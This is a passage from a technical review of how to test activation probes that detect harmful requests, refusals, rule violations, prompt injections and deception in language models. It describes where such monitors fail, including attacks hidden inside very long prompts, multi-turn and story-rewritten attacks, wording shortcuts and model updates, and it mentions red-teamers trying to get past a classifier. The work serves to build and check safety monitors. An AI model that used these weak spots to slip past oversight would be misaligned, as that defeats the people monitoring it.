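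The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute chat models' needless refusals of these prompts to the same weakness, which they call "lexical overfitting". The probes seem to have used both trigger words and phrasing, because they failed on XSTest, which puts trigger words in safe questions, and on the cleaned prompts, which keep the phrasing of harmful requests without their trigger words.

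When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful or harmless, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of those in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. However, asking leads a model to judge the prompt, so that judgement may not be present in its activations when it isn't asked.

### A shifted score or a lost ranking?

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall at the old threshold. If the threshold is 5 and every harmful prompt in a new collection scores 4, accuracy is 0%. If harmless prompts in the same style score 1, the ranking is still perfect, and lowering the threshold to 2.5 would fix the detector. If they also score 4, no threshold would separate them from the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures for the harmful sets would be the same in both cases.

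Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injected text. In applications like those in the training data, the standard probes ranked attacks above clean twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87. But at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean twins. Accuracy on the twins alone would therefore have been 20%, which would have made the probes' ranking look much worse than it was.

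Wang and colleagues' results on Dolly provide a partial check. The table shows the percentage of each unseen set that the probes flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
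| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. A shift that affected the scores of all the new prompts equally can't explain this, because the probes should still have flagged a larger share of the harmful ones. The probes may have learned to flag questions, since both harmful training sets consist largely of questions and the harmless set, Alpaca, largely of commands. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while Dolly includes many questions. On this evidence, Wang and colleagues are probably right that wording misled the probes, although an AUROC for each pair of datasets would have shown how badly.

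The paraphrasing experiment has a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues report it only for harmless prompts. A probe that labels nearly everything reworded by GPT-4o as harmless would show the same recovery. Rewording the harmful prompts too would have tested this. If the probes still flagged the reworded harmful prompts, they would have to be detecting more than phrasing.

Most of these probes used the last layer, which is rarely the best choice. Wang and colleagues also tried the first and middle layers of three models, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set. Middle-layer probes recognised 32% to 46% of AdvBench's prompts, and last-layer probes 34% to 43%, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. Even first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so a probe needs little or no representation of harm to do well on that data.

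### Deleting the rule

Like Wang and colleagues, Sadhu and colleagues changed part of the text and checked whether the detector's output changed. Their detectors check whether a situation breaks a written rule. For example, if a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company has kept it for 400 days, the detector should report a violation. It should not report one if the rule is missing or replaced with an unrelated one.

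They rebuilt their difference-in-means detector on Llama-3.2-1B with the rule intact, altered or missing, and averaged the AUROC over 20 areas of regulation.

| Text in each example | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and the situation | 0.952 |
| Situation only | 0.955 |
| Shuffled rule and the situation | 0.955 |
| Rule from another area and the situation | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

The detector did just as well without the rule. A separate classifier called Latent Policy Guard, designed to apply whatever rule it receives, had a similar problem. It cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the same conduct, the classifier changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

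Ignoring the rule isn't necessarily a fault in a detector on the first dataset, because the situation alone nearly always predicts the label. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two situations so that neither the rule nor the situation predicts the label on its own. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. One situation has a retail account and the other an institutional account, each with $2,500. Under the first rule, simplified checks are a violation for the retail account and allowed for the institutional one. The second rule reverses both labels.

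A word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on these cases, and the existing activation detectors had 0.50 to 0.54. The best of several probes trained on the new cases had 0.670. These results are weaker evidence that the probes are superficial than they seem, because the cases are also hard for a language model to answer without reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model was at chance (0.507) when it had to answer with a single token, but had an AUROC of 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason step by step. Before that reasoning, the activations may contain little information about the answer for a probe to detect. Recognising that a request is harmful usually doesn't require such reasoning.

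The audit also found that a classifier could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks from words alone. On one of them, DynaBench, a word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.784 for the activation detector. The word-based classifier also scored slightly higher on AIReg-Bench, 0.957 to 0.943, even though human experts had labelled that benchmark, so careful labels don't prevent the problem. Tone also helped identify violations. Across the 20 areas of regulation in the main dataset, a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews detected violations with an average AUROC of 0.914.

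Sadhu and colleagues then combined 11 compliance and safety datasets, holding out each one in turn for testing. The activation detector and a word-frequency classifier both had an average AUROC of 0.728 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.557 for random directions. On the main compliance dataset, the activation detector scored 0.783 and the word-frequency classifier 0.523, but on a set of legal questions the activation detector scored 0.549 and the word-frequency classifier 0.865. The activation detector did better on five datasets and the word-frequency classifier on six. When the researchers held out all the compliance datasets or all the safety datasets at once, the activation detector's AUROC on the held-out kind fell to about 0.5.

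The audit tests rule compliance, but its method also applies to refusal, because refusals also depend on parts of the prompt that a researcher can swap. For instance, one system prompt could tell a model to answer only cooking questions and another only gardening questions. The user then asks either how to roast carrots or how to grow them. A model that follows its instructions will decline the two of the four combinations in which the question is off-topic, so neither the system prompt nor the question alone predicts a refusal. A refusal detector should flag those two combinations, and a harmfulness detector should flag none, since both questions are harmless.

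### Prompts with matched wording

When researchers control the wording, probes often still work. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, combined sentence templates with pairs of harmful and harmless actions of similar length. A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on the resulting prompts, barely better than guessing. A linear probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B had 0.99. (Falcon-Mamba carries information between tokens by updating a running state instead of using attention.)

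The 0.99 may somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because prompts built from the same templates and actions resemble one another. In a stricter test, Bosco and Srinivasan held out one of XSTest's eight categories of unsafe prompt at a time. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.95, with a low of 0.78 when discrimination was held out. Their detector also wrongly flagged 21% of OR-Bench's difficult harmless prompts. So it responded to more than surface features, but it wasn't reliable on every kind of prompt.

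XSTest's matched safe and unsafe questions provide another control for wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used them to train probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test held out one type of safe question together with its unsafe counterparts, so a probe tested on "How can I kill a Python process?" had not been trained on any other questions of that type. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters.

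On a separate test set drawn from OR-Bench and Alpaca, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the difficult prompts that OR-Bench labels harmless. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, but some of the flags were probably correct, because Zhou and colleagues' experts judged many of these prompts to be harmful.

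In a related task, a probe also relied partly on wording, but it used other information too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate, compared with 83% to 86% for text-only classifiers. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60%, and that of the text-only classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%.

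There is also evidence that harmfulness directions can carry over to new datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in 12 models, 100 examples per class were enough to find a direction that worked on three unseen collections of harmful prompts. But the direction found using the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one found at the same layer using the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first left the second almost intact. Two detectors can therefore both work on new data while relying on different information.

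### When an alarming word does cause a refusal

A single alarming word can make a model refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated alarming word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their models had answered at least some of the time. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. A refusal detector whose score rises when "bomb" appears may therefore be predicting the model's behaviour correctly, so researchers need the model's actual replies to count false alarms.

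Zhang and colleagues paired alarming words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden", to separate the effect of an alarming word from the effect of adding any word. They added each word to the same 96 prompts and measured the difference in activations within each pair. At the end of the prompt, different alarming words moved the activations in much the same direction. For new prompts and words, the size of this movement correlated with the change in the refusal rate (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect). At the alarming word itself, most of the difference was specific to that word, and the correlation was about 0.2. An alarming word may therefore mislead a refusal detector more easily if the detector uses the highest score from any token than if it uses only the end of the prompt.

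### Training on hard negatives

Researchers can make a shortcut less useful by training the detector on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that share the misleading cue. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a detector trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts had learned to recognise the standard text that often surrounds adversarial prompts. It flagged 78% of harmless requests surrounded by the same text. After they added such requests to the harmless training examples, it flagged none of them and still caught all the harmful ones. This worked in most of their models, but at one location in Zamba2, which combines attention with a Mamba-style running state, the detector still flagged every harmless request of this kind.

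Kale and Vishwanath compared two kinds of hard negative. One was the clean twin, and the other was the "look-alike", a harmless notice in the same formatting as an attack. They changed only the training data and kept the classifier and layer the same. The table shows the median percentage of harmless cases that the probes flagged in six models.

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
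|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| With clean twins added | 22 | 89 | 50 |
| With look-alikes added | 37 | 12 | 42 |
| With both added | 16 | 9 | 26 |

Clean twins did little to stop false alarms on look-alikes. Each kind of hard negative mainly removed the shortcut it was built to expose. The last column is encouraging because false alarms on harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, fell from 85% to 26% even though no probe was trained on such instructions.

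In applications the probes hadn't seen, the final probe with the full set of additions flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. But it was better at separating those attacks from their clean counterparts, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78, so much of the drop in detection came from the threshold.

### Building a matched contrast set

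To build a matched contrast set, the researcher first has to choose between harmfulness and refusal, because they need different pairs.

| Target | Positive example | Negative example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How can a shoplifter recognise a store detective? | How can a store detective recognise a shoplifter? | Every word, the length and the sentence form |
| Refusal | How do I kill a Python process? (the model refuses) | How do I kill a Java process? (the model answers) | Harmlessness, the alarming word and the sentence form |

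In the first pair, the two questions contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A classifier that uses short phrases could still learn that "can a shoplifter" signals harm. The set therefore also needs harmless questions that contain that phrase, such as "How can a shoplifter pay back a shop?"

The refusal pair is only an example, because models differ in what they refuse. The researcher has to write many candidate pairs, generate several replies to each prompt, and keep the pairs in which the model consistently refuses one prompt and answers the other. Across the set, names such as "Python" and "Java" should appear about equally often on both sides. Otherwise, a probe could learn to predict refusals from the name of the programming language.

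Someone who doesn't know the intended labels should then judge whether each prompt is harmful, since a small edit can change the meaning more or less than its writer expected. As with other related prompts, both prompts in a pair should stay in the same data split. Otherwise, a probe that detects the topic will tend to mislabel the test prompt by giving it the label of its partner in the training data.

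Before training a probe, the researcher should run text-only classifiers on the same split, using single words, short phrases, character sequences and length. If any of them has an AUROC well above 0.5, its most heavily weighted features show which wording still needs balancing. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into a vector, is a harder baseline to beat because it also captures some meaning. If the probe does no better than this baseline, there is little reason to use the chat model's activations.

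Matched pairs also allow a simple test without a threshold, in which the researcher counts how often the positive example scores higher than its partner. With 50 test pairs, guessing would get 25 right on average and 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. To choose a threshold, the researcher also needs ordinary prompts, because a detector can score nearly every positive example above its partner and still flag both.

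## Does the detector work on data it was not built from?

Even a detector built on well-matched prompts can fail on a new dataset. Either its scores no longer rank refused prompts above answered ones, or the ranking holds but the threshold no longer separates the two groups. The table shows both failures with invented scores for a refusal detector whose threshold is 50.

| Dataset | Refused prompts | Answered prompts | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
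|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90, 80, 70 | 40, 30, 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| New dataset A | 35, 25, 15 | 10, 5, 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| New dataset B | 75, 45, 15 | 60, 30, 10 | 0.67 | 33% | 33% |

On dataset A, the detector catches none of the refused prompts, but lowering the threshold to 12 would make it perfect again. A few labelled prompts from that dataset may be enough to find the new threshold. On dataset B, no threshold separates refused prompts from answered ones, because one answered prompt scores higher than two of the refused ones. Fixing this requires a new direction or different training data.

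Mixing datasets can lower the AUROC even when the detector only needs a different threshold for each one. The detector ranks prompts perfectly within both the familiar data and dataset A, but the AUROC falls to 0.83 when we combine them, because some refused prompts from A score below answered prompts from the familiar data. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator who has to use one threshold for all traffic.

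### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation rarely exposes either failure. The researcher mixes all the datasets and splits the mixture into, for example, five parts, then tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Prompts from every dataset therefore end up in both training and testing. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher removes one whole dataset, builds the detector on the rest, scores the removed dataset, and repeats this for each dataset. Sadhu and colleagues tested their compliance detectors this way.

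Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two methods on 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, adversarial prompts, hidden instructions and attempts to extract a password. Prompts were labelled malicious or benign, so the results are about something closer to harmfulness than to refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. In Gemma-3-27B the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and in two small Qwen-3.5 models it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. Fomin puts the gap at 0.080 to 0.165.

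One reason for the gap is that six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe that recognises the Enron email collection can label all of its emails correctly without detecting malice. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, so a probe could have used this shortcut.

The gap includes both threshold failure and ranking failure, because Fomin calculated each AUROC over all the held-out datasets together, and each dataset's scores came from a different probe. The best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is direct evidence of threshold failure. There is also evidence of ranking failure, because the AUROC within a single dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 among the datasets with both kinds of prompt. The lowest was for a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

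Results varied too much between datasets for the average to be a useful guide. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of plain harmful requests. It flagged 99% of one set of attacks on tool-using agents, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model flagged none of them. Reading the final end-of-prompt token instead of the marker that closes the user's turn raised the HarmBench rate to 65% but lowered the rate for a set of malicious emails from 71% to 29%.

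Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Fomin also used accuracy on the leave-one-dataset-out test to choose each model's layer and token position, so the reported figures are probably slightly high.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and they changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst one removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, so those directions apparently also carried information about malice.

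The probe still caught more hidden instructions than Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, though it caught fewer plain harmful requests. When both were set to flag 3% of benign prompts, the probe caught 60% of hidden instructions and Llama Guard caught 27%. For plain harmful requests, the probe caught 64% and Llama Guard caught 97%.

To test a refusal detector on a held-out dataset, the researcher should choose the layer and threshold without using that dataset. The dataset should contain both refused and answered prompts, because calculating an AUROC requires both.

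### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Adding an instruction after the user's message did improve ranking on new datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, which the software then discards so that it doesn't affect the reply.

The tests covered 13 benchmarks and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B), again leaving out one dataset at a time. Nine of the benchmarks contained malicious prompts, and each of these was ranked against the same pool of benign prompts, which gives an AUROC even for datasets with no benign prompts of their own. A classification instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, and it helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

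The categories hardly mattered for ranking. Instructing the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either, produced a gain of 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. Unrelated text and an instruction to read carefully did not raise Llama's average.

At a false positive rate of 1%, however, one classification instruction raised the probe's recall on Llama and the other lowered it. On average, the probe caught 31% of malicious prompts with no instruction, 51% when the instruction named the real categories, and 22% when it used "A" and "B". These figures assume that the threshold was adjusted to produce the 1% rate on the test data, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen earlier would still produce it.

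The method suits a harmfulness detector better than a refusal detector. The activation after an instruction to classify reflects how the model prepares to name a category, which may differ from how it prepares to answer or decline the original request. David and Fomin didn't test refusal.

### One unfamiliar dataset isn't enough

A detector may pass a test on new data because that data resembles the old in a way the researcher hasn't considered. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including deception. In each training pair for deception, one system prompt described the assistant as honest and the other described it as deceptive, but the assistant began to state a fact in the same words both times. The probes used only the model's activations on those words.

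They tested the probes on two other datasets. In AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers are again identical and only the background information differs. In the role-play dataset, a character with a reason to lie gives either an honest or a deceptive answer, so the answers differ. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Deception probe | Held-out familiar data | AI Liar | Role-play |
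|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference in means, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, attention-weighted | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

Testing only on AI Liar would have suggested that four of the five probes work on new data. On role-play, the probes were poor even at ranking answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 1% to 8% of deceptive answers, while guessing would catch 1%. Scores on familiar data would not have revealed this weakness either, because three probes had the same perfect score there.

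Probes for other behaviours also did worse on new data. The AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by 0.20 to 0.28 when Bajwa and Poesio tested them on real conversations instead of synthetic single messages. The best probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) fell less, from 0.976 to 0.879, but the test used arithmetic questions with the same template as the training data.

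Model size may explain part of the drop. Bajwa and Poesio point out that Apollo Research's logistic-regression probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-play data. The two projects differed in more than model size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Still, a poor result in a small model doesn't show that the same method will fail in a large one.

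For refusal, a comparable change would be going from direct questions to requests inside a story, a long conversation or a tool call. Going from AdvBench to HarmBench tests a detector on new prompts of much the same kind.

### The Gemini probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind built such changes into its tests. The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini 2.5 Flash detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not refusals. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Even the ordinary traffic differed, since the training traffic came from one Google service and the validation and test traffic from another. Four kinds of data appeared only in the final test:

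- very long ordinary coding prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens
- very long prompts with an attack before, after or among large amounts of code
- attacks altered with published adversarial techniques
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

The table shows error rates for some of the probes and for three Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The weighted error covers all nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The windowed probe is the ten-token design that Kramár and colleagues selected.

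| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
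| Windowed probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.2% |

The first two probes did reasonably well on attacks in short prompts but missed most of those in long prompts, as expected of probes that average over the whole prompt. They also raised few or no false alarms on long prompts, which suggests that long prompts generally got lower scores. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks. But a short attack adds so little to an average over 900,000 tokens that ordinary differences between two pieces of code could easily hide it. In that case, long prompts with attacks would not reliably score higher than harmless ones of the same length.

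Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's missed long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. Neither approach reliably detected multi-turn attacks, where a conversation becomes malicious over several messages. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of them, even though the training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

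The language models Flash and Pro had the lowest weighted errors, but the uncertainty is wide. The probes cost far less to run. The windowed probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. The language models in this comparison date from 2025, and a current one would probably be harder for the probes to match.

### Anthropic's probes on production traffic

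*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on real traffic for a system designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. Because the second stage makes the final decision, the first can produce more false alarms.

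When Anthropic ran the system on production traffic without letting it affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier system without probes flagged 0.38%. The paper calls this the "refusal rate", meaning the share of exchanges the classifier would block, whatever the model would have done. The new system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

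This is stronger evidence about false alarms than a benchmark can give. Even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. That rate is for the whole system, and the probe alone may have a much higher one. The data doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. The main evidence that the system catches misuse comes from more than 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to get past it. None of them found a single method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. Determined adversaries are still a problem for detectors of this kind.

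### Prompts in other languages

A refusal direction from English prompts seems to carry over to many other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and computed a difference in means for each language. The directions were roughly parallel. The English direction also affected behaviour in the other languages. For example, when they added it to Gemma-2-9B's activations, the model answered 28% of harmful Yoruba requests, down from 58%.

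One threshold may not fit every language, even when the directions are parallel. Wang and colleagues measured how well the harmful and harmless groups separated using the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and 0 means they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. The gaps between English and the other languages were smaller in Gemma, where the score was 0.31 for English and 0.23 to 0.29 for the four other languages reported.

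A low silhouette score is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would perform. The score depends on distances between whole activations, whereas a detector uses only the projection onto one direction. Two groups can be widely scattered and still separate cleanly along that direction. The score is also only loosely related to refusal. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. AUROCs and false positive rates for each language would measure the detector's performance more directly.

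The model answers most of the requests translated into Yoruba, so translating a labelled test set isn't enough to test a refusal detector. The researcher also has to generate and grade replies in each language, then check both the ranking and the threshold. Machine translations may differ from what native speakers write, so some test prompts should come from native speakers.

### When the model changes

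Developers often compress a model or train it further after someone has built a detector for it. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with less precision, and pruning by setting some of them to zero. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After quantisation, the best layer and token position stayed the same, and the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the old one. After pruning, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

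The lowest figures probably overstate how much pruning changed the model. In four of the five pruned models, the search picked a new layer, a new token position or both, so the cosine compares directions from different places. In the fifth, where both stayed the same, the cosine was 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili didn't test the old direction as a detector. At a cosine of 0.90, it could work as well as before or less well, depending on how the activations vary within each group.

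Fine-tuning seems to be a bigger risk to detectors than quantisation. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that quantisation left most existing probes intact, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights often made them unreliable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes built on XSTest lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after Qwen2.5-3B received a small amount of extra refusal training, but quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

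After fine-tuning, a model's activations usually still separate refused prompts from answered ones, but along a different direction. Suppose that refused prompts originally average (6, 0) and answered ones (2, 0), and the detector flags prompts whose first coordinate is above 4. Fine-tuning then rotates the difference between the averages by 60 degrees, which moves the refused average to (4, 3.46) and leaves the answered average at (2, 0). Along the old direction, the averages are now 2 apart instead of 4, and the refused average is exactly at the threshold, so the detector would miss about half of the refusals. Recomputing the difference in means would give a new direction along which the averages are again 4 apart.

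*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that realigning the new activations with the old ones sometimes repaired a probe without needing any labels. *Relative Representations* reduced the loss by describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. Those similarities stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together.

After a model is updated, a detector can still rank prompts well even though its old threshold no longer works. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a case in which a harmfulness probe kept its AUROC after pruning but flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold. The probe's AUROC also didn't show whether the pruned model still refused harmful requests. Not every update causes this problem. In the same paper, the false positive rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor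 of two when probes were moved from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version.

A switch to an unrelated model always calls for a new direction, because the numbers in the two models' activations don't correspond to each other. After a change to the same model, the operator can rerun a fixed set of test prompts and work through these steps:

1. For a refusal detector, generate and grade the replies again.
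2. Score the prompts along the old direction and calculate the AUROC. If it has barely changed, keep the direction.
3. Check recall and the false positive rate at the old threshold. If they have changed, set a new threshold on separate prompts.
4. If the AUROC has fallen, recompute the direction at the same layer and token position, using fresh labels for the contrast set. If this doesn't restore the AUROC, search the other layers and positions again.
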